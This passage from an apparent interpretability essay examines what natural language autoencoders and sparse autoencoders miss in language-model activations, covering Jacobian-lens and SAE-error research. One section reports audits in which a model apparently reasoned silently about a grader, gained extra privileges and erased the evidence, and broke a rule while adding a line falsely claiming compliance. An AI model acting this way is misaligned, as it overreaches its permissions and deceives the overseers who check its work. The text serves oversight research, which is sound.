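Even when the text gives an accurate value, the reconstructor has to put it in the right place in the reconstruction. The reconstructor is built from the same model, so it may already map a numeral to a point on the number helix, but it also has to learn where a character count or a temperature belongs. It can probably learn some of this, since Blasi Núñez and colleagues found, using word analogies, that an NLA's mapping from activations to text preserves some of the compositional structure of activation space.

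Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs currently give no insight into the geometry of representations. This limits what a reader can learn about shape, but it doesn't imply that the values are missing. An NLA could name the right day every time, and lose nothing about the day, without any of its texts revealing that the days form a circle, because each text describes one activation and the circle is a pattern across many. They also suggest that NLAs may be able to access information stored in nonlinear ways that SAEs and linear probes miss, so curved storage need not be an obstacle in itself.

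A reader can use a number only if they know what it measures. From "42 characters into a 50-character line", a reader can work out that "tin" will fit and "aluminum" will not. But researchers could draw the character-count curve only because they already knew which quantity to sort the activations by. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which maps how language models encode probability distributions on curved surfaces, notes that such continuous scales are harder to identify in natural language. Bhalla and colleagues' automatic search did find one that nobody had specified in advance, which they interpreted as the degree of measurement error in scientific writing. If a scale matches nothing that people recognise, its value might help the reconstructor, but a reader would need a new concept to use it, however precisely it was stated.

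## The view that the remainder precedes or escapes concepts

A text can at least give a number on a scale that nobody recognises. On the fourth account, even a writer with a perfect view of the activation would find nothing to describe in part of the remainder, because that part consists of steps in a computation that have not yet produced anything with a name, or never will. Such content is usually called "unverbalizable", but that word can mean at least four things, and much of the evidence that looks relevant bears on only one of them.

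### Four things "unverbalizable" can mean

In its strongest sense, the word means that no sentence, however long, can express the content. Taken literally, this can't be true of an activation that comes from English input, because the input text already determines the activation, as shown earlier. The claim is interesting only if expressing a state means saying what it does in the model. It is hard to see what a published example of such content would look like.

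It is more plausible that language can express the remainder, but only at length. Suppose a later layer responds to a weighted mixture of 300 unrelated facts about the input. Someone could list the facts and their weights in English, but the list would be several times longer than an NLA's text, and a reader would probably still not know what the mixture is for.

Alternatively, a short sentence may exist that the model can't produce. The backdoor trigger from the first section is an example if it is an ordinary phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would detect this kind of information. They add that mechanistic methods might not have the same blind spot, and that it doesn't seem to have hindered their audits so far. Their experience with audits is only mildly reassuring, because an auditor is unlikely to notice something that the text never mentions.

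A verbalizer might also produce a sentence that no human reader can use. If it wrote "blicket" whenever some obscure state occurred, the reconstructor could learn what the word stands for, but a person would learn only that the state had occurred again.

If the only obstacle is that the model can't produce the sentence, the content could still be put into words, so it is not unverbalizable in the sense defined at the start. The fourth account requires English itself to be inadequate for expressing the content, either because the description would be too long or because readers have no concept to attach to the words.

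Philosophers have had a similar argument about perception. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans pointed out that people can tell apart far more shades of colour than they have colour concepts for, which suggests that experience is finer-grained than concepts. John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that a person looking at a shade can think of it as "that shade", and that this is a concept as fine-grained as the experience. Evans's point is mainly about existing vocabulary, which a paint chart with numbered shades could extend. McDowell's reply depends on having the sample in view. A verbalizer receives the activation itself, but the reconstructor and the human reader get only the text, and they could not identify the activation from the words "that state".

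McDowell also required that the person be able to keep the concept for at least a short time after the sample is gone. Diana Raffman objected in *On the Persistence of Phenomenology* (1995) that memory is too coarse for this. People can see that two very similar shades differ when the shades are side by side, but can't tell which of the two they are looking at when one is shown alone later. So people can notice a difference when comparing two shades without being able to label each shade consistently. A verbalizer is in much the same position, since it receives one activation at a time and is rewarded for a word only if it uses the word consistently enough for the reconstructor to learn it. The model's later layers can respond to a small difference directly, without a label.

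### Directions that a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of an activation that a model can talk about. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small nudge to the activation h at one token. The nudge changes the final layer's state at that token and at later ones. For small nudges the response is linear, so a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The researchers average this matrix over tokens and over a thousand prompts:

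J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)], for all positions t′ at or after t

They then apply the model's own unembedding matrix W_U, which converts a final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to say now or later. Each row of W_U J is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token. The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say "spider" with whatever role spiders play in that prompt.

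When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks high in the lens at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70 per cent of the time.

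There are more tokens than dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough of these directions can reproduce any activation. To get a meaningful share, the researchers allow only a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space, and the sum closest to an activation is its J-space component. The cap serves the same purpose as the length limit on an NLA's text, because without a limit everything would count as verbalizable. With the cap, the J-space component never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

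NLAs explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in Claude models' activations, so the 90 per cent that lies outside the J-space cannot all be unverbalizable. Even if the text recovered the whole J-space component, an NLA with an FVE of 0.6 would still have to get about 50 percentage points from outside it. English can therefore express much more than the words a model is about to say. The comparison is loose because the models and baselines differ, but the gap is much too large for that to change the conclusion.

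The lens also understates what a model is ready to say, because each direction stands for a single token. In one test it showed only "black" where the context was about blackmail. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built a more expensive version, the oracle lens, that describes an activation with short phrases. At the same point it gave "blackmail him by revealing". On Claude Haiku 4.5 the phrases explained 31 per cent of the variance on average. (They first rescaled the activations so that every direction had equal variance, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 per cent.)

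### What the rest of the activation does

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues split Sonnet 4.5's representation of a concept into a J-space component and a remainder to see what the J-space contributes. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" some concept and subtracted the average over other concepts. The J-space component held only 6 to 7 per cent of the resulting vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped in a different sport along either the J-space component or the remainder, at equal strength.

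| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The token directions themselves | 88% |
| The J-space component of the concept | 59% |
| The rest of the concept's vector | 5% |

Even the 5 per cent depended on the J-space. The effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values to stop later layers from copying the new concept into them.

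About 93 per cent of a concept's vector does almost nothing to help the model name the concept, but it does have other effects. In one experiment, the model was given a passage in Spanish, and researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while it processed the question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the passage. This suggests that the model writes Spanish using information largely outside the part of the vector that helps it name the language.

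Removing the ten most active J-space directions at every token, across many layers, produced the same division on a larger scale. Performance barely dropped on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage. It fell to nearly zero on questions with an unstated middle step, and got much worse on translation and summarising.

These results go against one version of the fourth account, in which content that a model doesn't report must be strange. Much of what the researchers found outside the J-space is easy to describe with familiar concepts. They sorted SAE features by how sharply each one pointed at a few tokens, and those that pointed at none in particular were mostly syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in a countdown loop, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. The model has no single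 word for these, and its output rarely needs to mention them.

The character count from the previous section is an even clearer case. When the model only had to continue a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed nothing. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. The same swap now changed the answer to 65. The information was available both times, but the model put it into a form it could report only when asked about it.

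The J-space can be important despite its small share of the variance, because the next MLP block amplifies J-space directions by up to about ten times as much as random ones. If that block were linear, a 7 per cent share of the variance with a gain of 10 would contribute 0.07 × 10² = 7 units to the squared response, against 0.93 from everything else with a gain of 1. Real blocks aren't linear, and the researchers warn that the gain may depend on context, but the amplification would explain how such a small component can determine what the model says.

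Some of the researchers' findings are compatible with content that has no name. At some positions they can't make sense of the top words in the lens, and they can't tell whether the cause is noise in the averaging, a concept with no single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. Their reasoning experiments were also all built around an intermediate step that has a name, such as a country or an animal, so they could not have included a step without one.

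### Results on open models

The work on open models mostly supports the layered structure that the workspace paper describes, but it provides less evidence about the 10 per cent. In *J-space, open models*, Elie, who is not a specialist and let an AI agent run most of the experiments, computed the same averaged Jacobians for 4,096 common tokens. In Qwen3-1.7B, the directions fall into an early, a long middle and a short late block of layers, as they do in the Claude models, and the edges of these blocks recur across the experiments. Elie measures capacity as the number of directions the 4,096 vectors effectively use, which is between 200 and 600. This number describes the whole dictionary, so it can't be converted into a share of any one activation.

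One of Elie's results weakens the comparison with a mind that holds a thought. If the middle layers stored thoughts over time, a nudge there should affect the output for longer than a nudge elsewhere. With 128-token texts, the effect in one middle layer seemed nearly constant from about 12 tokens later to 96. But with 4,096-token texts it fell to 26 per cent over the same distance, and early layers kept their influence longer than middle ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues answer that attention lets a model look up any earlier token's state from lower layers, so nothing has to stay active.

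*JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the lens for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, calculates a Jacobian that matches direct measurement to within about 1 to 2 per cent. This confirms the lens's arithmetic but doesn't show that its output has been interpreted correctly. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, finds compelling evidence that models have some space for the intermediate results of a computation, and describes the lens as a useful but limited way to read it.

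### Before a concept has formed

"Pre-conceptual" is best understood in terms of timing. A layer partway through a computation may hold something that is not yet a named result but that later layers will turn into one. This can happen even if the model's reasoning always ends in ordinary words.

An experiment in the workspace paper shows this without using the lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries. They measured where the activation at that token lay on the line between the activations that each country produced alone. In early layers it followed the mixture smoothly, so an even mixture put it about halfway. From a little over a third of the way up the model, it usually sat close to one country or the other, and a small change in the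 mixture could move it from one to the other.

An early activation in this experiment stands for neither country, but language can still describe it quite well as "halfway between France and China". By the middle of the band of layers that the researchers call the workspace, nearly all the activations had settled on one country, both inside and outside the J-space. The Claude NLAs read a layer two-thirds of the way up the model, which is roughly the middle of that band. Unresolved choices between two named things are therefore unlikely to make up much of the NLAs' remainder, at least for single words like these.

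Longer computations can still be unfinished at two-thirds depth. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. In the lens, the first intermediate result, 21, reaches the top of the ranking about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 follows about eight percentage points later, and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers. An NLA at two-thirds depth would read the activation just before any of these numbers reached the top. All three are already rising in the ranking by then, so the activation presumably contains partial information about each.

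Partial information often has a name too. The "ends with 91" features mentioned earlier represent a fragment of an answer that anyone can understand. A fragment would be pre-conceptual in the fourth account's sense only if it were something like a sum of many neurons' outputs that means nothing until the next layer combines it with another such sum. Networks very probably contain sums like that, since training doesn't require each step to make sense by itself. How much of an activation they occupy is unknown, and the lens is poorly suited to finding out, because its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, where one would most expect such sums. The researchers can't say whether those layers hold nothing verbalizable or whether the lens fails so far from the output. The second possibility deserves some weight, since Bazzani and Mossing's NLA identified some secret words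 more reliably from an early layer.

### What a model cannot report but a text can

If a model fails to answer a question about something it has processed, it is tempting to conclude that the information has no verbal form. Bazzani and Mossing tested three cases where this conclusion would be wrong. They chose properties of a text that should help a model predict the next word, but that assistants probably get little training in naming:

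- the age of a blog's author, in three groups
- the period of a prose passage written between 1700 and 1920, in three eras
- the native language of someone writing an essay in English, out of nine

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to name the property either from the document itself or from an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations taken at random points in it. They worded the request in 32 ways, in case one wording suited one kind of evidence. With almost every wording, Qwen did better from the descriptions than from the document.

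This result seems odd at first sight, since the descriptions come from Qwen's own activations and can't contain more about the document than the document does. But the verbalizer is a copy of Qwen trained to describe whatever helps rebuild the activation, which evidently includes style and period. The ordinary Qwen had much the same information inside it but didn't turn it into an answer. Qwen isn't good at reporting these properties when asked, but Claude Opus 4.8 does much better from the documents alone, which confirms that language can express them.

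The verbalizer may have inferred some of its description. It is a language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could draw conclusions that go beyond what the activation encodes. For example, it might describe a vector that encodes only "long sentences, archaic spelling" as "eighteenth-century prose". Even so, a modified copy of the same model found a short English description of something the model had failed to report.

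An NLA can also describe content that the Jacobian lens misses. In the Russian case described earlier, the NLA's texts identified the language at positions before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue. An automated investigator that used the lens found nothing specifically Russian at those positions. The texts' identification of Russian was probably not a guess, because the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Absence from the J-space is therefore poor evidence that language cannot express the content, as is a failed answer.

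A backdoor trigger might be harder to report than a writer's period. The period affects every sentence, so reporting it could help the reconstructor throughout the training data, whereas a trigger might never occur in that data. If the trigger is also absent from the current input, the current activation may not represent it. The trigger would then exist only in the weights, as a disposition to react, and would not be in the remainder either. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related finding by Karvonen and colleagues that NLAs and several other activation-based methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A single activation may not contain information about what a model would do in other circumstances.

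### Reasoning that stays off the page

The question is more pressing now that models do a good deal of reasoning that they don't write out. An unwritten step doesn't have to be in words, only in a form the next layer can use. Several audits in 2026 reported such reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing recount that Anthropic's researchers, while training Claude Opus 4.8, used NLAs to spot episodes in which it seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a system and then removed the evidence, and the NLA's texts described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe another case, in which Mythos Preview broke a rule against using macros, a kind of code shortcut, and added a line to its code declaring that it had used none. The NLA's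 texts described that line as a way of misleading a grader.

These individual cases don't show whether newer models reason silently more than older ones. The closest measurement comes from an experiment in which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as citrus fruits or the value of 3² − 2. The requested idea appeared in the lens during the copying and tended to appear more often in larger models, but this is a trend with size rather than age, and only on tasks where the models were told what to think about. They also found that removing J-space content harmed a model's mathematics much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. They take this to mean that the written steps do work the J-space would otherwise have to do.

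There is some reason to expect that unwritten steps will usually have names too. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to the vocabulary is convenient for any result that many later parts of the network may need. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason the J-space consists of words. People also act with their bodies, and their conscious thoughts include images and intended movements that have no compact description. If this explanation is right, models that generate images should develop a visual part of the workspace, and some of their intermediate steps would then be hard to put into words in much the way Evans had in mind.

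The argument covers only results that the model passes around widely. A computation that runs the same way every time doesn't need a common format, and the researchers warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic enough through practice to bypass the J-space. It might still be possible to describe such a behaviour in English, as it is with line breaks and Spanish grammar. But the researchers found every silent step in these reports with tools that output words, and those tools would have shown a step with no name as a few meaningless tokens or not at all.

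## Whether the remainder has structure

Tools that output words can miss a state that has no name, but the remainder is a vector, so researchers can study it without putting it into words. Under the simplest version of the noise account, nothing about the activation should predict the remainder, and similar contexts should not produce similar remainders. Under the other three accounts, the remainder should show regularities, because content depends on what the model is processing.

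This test can support the noise account more easily than it can refute it. A remainder with no structure would almost certainly be noise, but one with structure could still fit any of the four accounts, because interference between features is also structured.

### What carries over from sparse autoencoders

Most of the evidence concerns SAEs, because researchers have studied them for longer and released many of them. Collections such as Gemma Scope contain many SAEs trained on the same model with different layers, sizes or sparsities, so their errors are easy to compare. NLAs are newer and much more expensive to train.

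SAEs and NLAs read the same kind of vector and minimise the same squared error, which barely penalises either for dropping content that accounts for little variance. They also seem to explain much the same things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between their NLAs' claims and the SAE features active on the same tokens, although the NLAs' claims were often more specific. The two methods can still miss different things. An SAE misses whatever isn't a sum of a few directions in its dictionary, while an NLA's text can be too short to include everything or get a detail wrong.

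Because an NLA samples its text at random, its remainder also has a part that SAE errors lack. Let r̄(h) be the average reconstruction over many texts for one activation h. Then

E‖h − r(t)‖² = E‖h − r̄(h)‖² + E‖r(t) − r̄(h)‖²

The last term is random variation from sampling, which nothing in the activation predicts. A remainder computed from a single text includes this variation, so it will look noisier than what the NLA consistently leaves out.

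### How predictable SAE errors are

As SAEs get larger, their error falls towards a level above zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggested that activations might contain something dense, such as Gaussian noise, that no small set of directions can capture. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), the most detailed study of SAE errors, examined the errors of 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to find out what larger SAEs still fail to capture.

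They recorded about 247,000 activations from 300 passages. For each SAE, they used 150,000 of these to fit a linear map from the activation x to the error e = x − SAE(x), and tested the map on the rest. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance. A second regression explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length, ‖e‖². The paper's summary reports that about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of its norm can be predicted.

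Token identity, the length of the activation, the number of active SAE directions and the model's own loss all predicted the size of the error much worse than the full activation did, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

Larger SAEs also have high error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues took pairs of SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 9B and multiplied the smaller one's squared error on each token by a single constant. The result predicted the larger one's squared error well, though less well when the SAEs differed more in size.

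Finally, they split each error into the part that the linear map predicts (linear error) and the part that it doesn't (nonlinear error). To compare them, they trained a new SAE on each part, using the errors of one Gemma 2 9B SAE for which the two parts were about the same size. They scored the interpretability of each new feature by having a language model write an explanation of it and use that explanation to predict where the feature would be active.

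| | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| With a larger dictionary at the same sparsity, middle layers | Shrinks | Stays roughly constant |
| With a better method of choosing the active directions | Falls slightly | Almost unchanged |
| Variance that the new SAE fails to explain | 54% | 59% |
| Interpretability of the new SAE's features | About 5 points higher | About 5 points lower |

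### What noise would do in the same tests

The linear map's success does not by itself rule out the noise account. An SAE's error is x − SAE(x), so anyone with the activation x and the SAE can compute the error exactly, whatever it contains. The only possible surprise is that a linear map does so well, and part of that success is automatic.

To see this, measure x, the reconstruction x̂ and the error e from their averages, and suppose that multiplying x̂ by a constant would not make it more accurate. In that case E[x̂·e] = 0, and since x = x̂ + e,

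E[e·x] = E[x̂·e] + E‖e‖² = E‖e‖²

Now let u be the unexplained share of the variance, 1 − FVE, and use ux as a prediction of the error. Because E‖x‖² = E‖e‖²/u, the prediction misses by

E‖e − ux‖² = E‖e‖² − 2uE‖e‖² + uE‖e‖² = (1 − u)E‖e‖²

This crude prediction explains a share u of the error's variance, and the best linear map explains at least as much. So if an SAE leaves 25 per cent of the variance unexplained, a linear map can predict at least 25 per cent of its error's variance, even if the activations are pure noise. This minimum is lower for larger SAEs because they leave less variance unexplained, which helps to explain why Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs have less predictable error vectors.

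Their map does more than multiply the activation by a constant. If it only did that, its predictions would have a cosine near 1 with the activation, but the actual cosine was about 0.5. Noise can produce that figure too. If activations were pure Gaussian noise with more variance in some directions than in others, and an autoencoder kept only the high-variance directions, the error would be an exactly linear function of the activation. If the dropped directions held a quarter of the variance, the error would typically be half as long as the activation, and the cosine between them would also be about 0.5.

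It is harder to explain a linearly predictable error length with this kind of noise. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so x and −x are equally likely, and in this example both give errors of the same length. A linear function that goes up for one must go down for the other, so it can't predict the length at all.

Features that switch on and off behave very differently. Suppose x is a sum of unit vectors yᵢ at right angles to each other, each either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ, and the SAE has failed to learn some of them. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the missing features that are present, which is exactly

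‖e‖² = (Σ sᵢyᵢ) · x

where the sum runs over all the features that the SAE has not learned. A linear probe therefore predicts the length perfectly. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the fit should be good but imperfect, and Engels and colleagues use this argument to explain their 70 to 95 per cent.

This counts against symmetric noise that is the same in every context, but not against noise whose size depends on the context. If activations were noisier in computer code than in ordinary prose, a probe that recognised code would predict larger errors there, and small and large SAEs would both reconstruct those activations poorly. The errors could still point in directions that the model doesn't use.

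The agreement between SAEs' remainders is ambiguous for a similar reason. Any component of an activation that no SAE captures ends up in every SAE's remainder, whether it is noise or content. Agreement can show that something in the remainder comes from the activation and not from one SAE's mistakes, but not whether the model uses it.

### Missing features, dense content and introduced error

Engels and colleagues offer a model of where the errors come from. They write the error as a sum of three parts:

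- features that the dictionary has not learned
- a dense component of the activation, which no small set of directions can represent
- error that the SAE introduces itself, for instance by giving a feature the wrong strength

They suggest that linear error consists mostly of the first two and nonlinear error mostly of the third. This fits the way linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow, since a larger dictionary can learn features that a smaller one lacks.

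There is independent evidence that large dictionaries lack features the model has. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough when asked, but a 34-million-feature SAE had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

The evidence that the two parts of the error differ in kind is weaker. A gap of five percentage points is modest, and the new SAE explained 41 per cent of the variance even in the nonlinear error. It is hard to tell how much structure that represents without knowing how well an SAE would do on artificial noise with the same covariance. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components of the model predicted between 4 and 14 per cent of the nonlinear error, so it isn't entirely a local mistake. It also worsens the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

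Engels and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data. They used one SAE's reconstructions as activations, so that they knew every feature, then added known amounts of noise and hid some of the features. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. But when they built the activations from random directions, the method failed even without added noise. The method therefore depends on real activations resembling sums of SAE directions. The experiments on activation plateaus described earlier give some reason to doubt that they do, because models responded differently to such sums than to real activations.

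The dense component is the main difficulty for the four accounts. Missing features are the SAE's counterpart to unsaid content, and introduced error resembles the reconstructor's mistakes. But Engels and colleagues define the dense component to include Gaussian noise, nonlinear features and anything else outside a low-dimensional linear subspace. Their method can estimate the component's size but doesn't show whether it means anything.

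### SAEs that specialise in one subject

If missing features cause much of the error, an SAE that covers fewer subjects should leave less error. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and comparing them with general-purpose SAEs from Gemma Scope.

The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than the general SAE at every level of sparsity. Some of their features represented specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis or the hair cells of the inner ear, while the general SAE's features on the same kind of text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". Much of what general SAEs leave out is therefore content that another SAE can learn.

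The errors of the medical SAEs were also less linearly predictable. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that these SAEs had captured most of the linear structure and left a smaller, more purely nonlinear error. But part of this drop is automatic, because the minimum predictability derived above falls as the SAE explains more.

They also report that nonlinear error was higher in the medical SAEs, which is harder to reconcile with a fixed floor of nonlinear error. They define nonlinear error as a share of the activation's variance, not of the error, so specialising increased it in absolute terms even though the total error fell. Perhaps the medical SAEs introduced more error of their own, since they trained on only 49 million tokens.

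The choice of training text can also determine whether a concept ends up in the remainder. O'Neill and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues' finding that SAEs trained on general text had no features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chats did. NLAs could have similar gaps. About 95 per cent of the training text for the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from post-training transcripts. The open-model NLAs, by contrast, used chat data for half of their reinforcement learning. The Claude NLAs may therefore leave out things when describing activations from chats that they would have learned to include with a different mix of training text.

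### A dense component in a few directions

Part of what SAEs handle badly has a very simple form. Most directions in an SAE's dictionary are active on few tokens, but some are active on a large share. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a direction dense if it is active on more than a tenth of tokens, and argues that dense directions reflect something real in the model rather than a flaw in training.

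Deng, Jin and colleagues tested whether dense directions come from a component that was never suited to a sparse code (*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, ICML 2026). Alongside the SAE, they added a small linear channel that could pass on any 24 dimensions of the activation without a sparsity limit. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the number of dense directions by up to 84 per cent and made the sparse part better at isolating individual concepts.

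The channel mostly learned the directions of highest variance and a few coordinates with unusually large values. Deng and colleagues found that these dimensions carry information about the topic. Removing the component reduced accuracy at classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7 per cent to chance, whereas removing 2,048 topic-related SAE features barely changed it.

This dense component is probably not a large part of an NLA's remainder. It has high variance, so a reconstructor gains a lot by getting it right, and NLA texts convey the general subject best. But a small error in it might do a lot of harm to the model's predictions. Removing the component multiplied the model's next-token loss by 7.5, while removing the 24 directions of highest variance, which were geometrically almost the same, multiplied it by only 2.8. The difference must come from a small part of the space, which an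 NLA could miss with hardly any effect on the FVE.

### How much a crude code can explain

Simple baselines help show what a remainder of 20 to 40 per cent could hold. One is k-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. In *stefanhex's shortform*, an interpretability researcher reports that this explains 72 to 87 per cent of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. (These figures correct an earlier version that used a different definition of explained variance.) The researcher doesn't count the result as evidence for or against SAEs.

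Even with a million clusters, a cluster label would carry only 20 bits. Under the capacity formula used earlier, 20 bits would explain about 5 per cent of the variance if there were 500 equally important dimensions. Activations must therefore be strongly clustered, or have most of their variance in a few dimensions, or both.

Outliers may also contribute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B occasionally produces activations much longer than the rest. Unless researchers rescale them, as they do for NLAs, a single cluster of outliers could account for a large share of the variance. The k-means figures are therefore not directly comparable with the NLAs' 60 to 80 per cent.

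K-means gives every member of a cluster the same reconstruction, so the 13 to 28 per cent that it leaves unexplained must contain everything that distinguishes one member from another, including any specific facts in the activations. NLAs leave a remainder of about the same size, which is therefore large enough to contain most of an activation's specific content.

Another baseline, principal component analysis, finds the directions that hold the most variance and keeps only those. SAEs can drift towards this solution too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that GPT-2 small SAEs began to learn many dense directions when 256 features could be active at once, and that the effect was much clearer at 512. Their features also seemed less interpretable. An autoencoder can thus improve its reconstruction by preserving more variance, without finding features that a person would recognise.

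### The NLA remainder itself

No published work appears to have examined the spectrum of an NLA's remainder (how its variance is spread over directions), measured how well the remainder agrees between training runs, or trained a probe on it. Bazzani and Mossing trained three NLAs of each main design from different random seeds, but they compared how well the texts did on their tests, not what the reconstructions missed. Dingeto used linear probes, but on the whole activation rather than the remainder.

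Agreement between autoencoders trained with different random seeds would be worth measuring, because autoencoders can reconstruct equally well but work differently. O'Neill and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same model and data learn substantially different features when only their random seeds differ.

A replication of the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, *exploring generalization in NLA's*, plots activations and reconstructions along their leading principal components. These components hold 45 per cent of the variance at layer 5 but only 9 per cent at layer 20, the layer the NLA reads. The official NLA for that layer leaves about 25 per cent of the variance unexplained. Even if it missed those components completely, they could account for only about 9 of the 25 percentage points, so most of the remainder is probably spread over other directions. The comparison is rough,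 because the two figures come from different texts and possibly from activations on different scales. A wide spread would fit noise, many small unsaid facts or many continuous quantities equally well.

Indirect evidence also suggests that the texts leave out information that is easy to read from the activation. Denamganaï describes a result from Chalnev's closely related method. Its texts were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes on the activations classified them better than the texts did. The missing information might be in the remainder, or the reconstructor might recover it from some pattern in the wording.

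The clearest structure found so far in an NLA's remainder is the constant offset on mathematics problems described earlier. Because the offset is the same for every problem, it carries no information about any particular one, and an analysis of the remainder would have to subtract such offsets before looking for content. The analysis would also have to allow for the fact that a linear map can predict some of the remainder whatever it contains. If an NLA has an FVE of 0.7 and its reconstructions are first scaled by the best constant, a linear map should predict about 30 per cent of the remainder, and only a clearly higher figure would need another explanation.

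## Whether the model uses the remainder

A remainder with structure fits all four accounts, so a better test is to remove it. This should make the model worse at something if the remainder is content, but barely affect the model if it is noise. Researchers have run this test on SAEs since at least 2024. For NLAs, the closest evidence comes from experiments designed to change a model's behaviour.

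### Splicing and its measures

In a splicing experiment, researchers run the model up to some layer, replace the activation with its reconstruction, and then run the later layers. This deletes the remainder, because the reconstruction is the activation minus the remainder. They then compare the new next-token probabilities, Q, with the normal ones, P.

The simplest measure is the rise in loss. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this rise as "splice cost" for SAEs on nine models. For Qwen-2.5-7B it was 0.115 nats per token, so the probability of the actual next token typically fell by about 11 per cent.

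The loss ignores every token except the right one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which NLA training uses as a penalty, covers the whole vocabulary:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The rise in loss averages the same logarithm over the tokens that actually occur. The two measures can differ on average because real text doesn't follow the model's own probabilities. Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, gives the example of a splice that leaves the right token's probability unchanged but changes which wrong tokens the model favours. The loss stays the same, although the model now behaves quite differently. A commenter on the post replied that changes among wrong tokens may be mostly random and not worth explaining. This raises the noise account's threshold problem again, because someone has to decide which changes in the output count.

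Many researchers instead report the share of loss recovered:

(L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_normal)

Here L_ablated is the loss after replacing the activation with a vector that carries no information about the input. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the average activation for this, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a vector of zeros. A score of 1 means that splicing in the reconstruction did not increase the loss, and a score of 0 means that it increased the loss to L_ablated.

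A more destructive baseline raises the score. Suppose a splice raises the loss from 2.5 to 2.8. If replacing the activation with zeros would raise the loss to 12.5, the share recovered is 97 per cent. If replacing it with the average activation would raise the loss only to 6.5, the share is 92.5 per cent. Both scores look excellent, but the rise in loss is harder to misread, because 0.3 is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters.

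### Damage from strange inputs

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction can raise the loss even if the remainder held nothing the model needed, because the reconstruction is an unusual input that later layers may handle badly.

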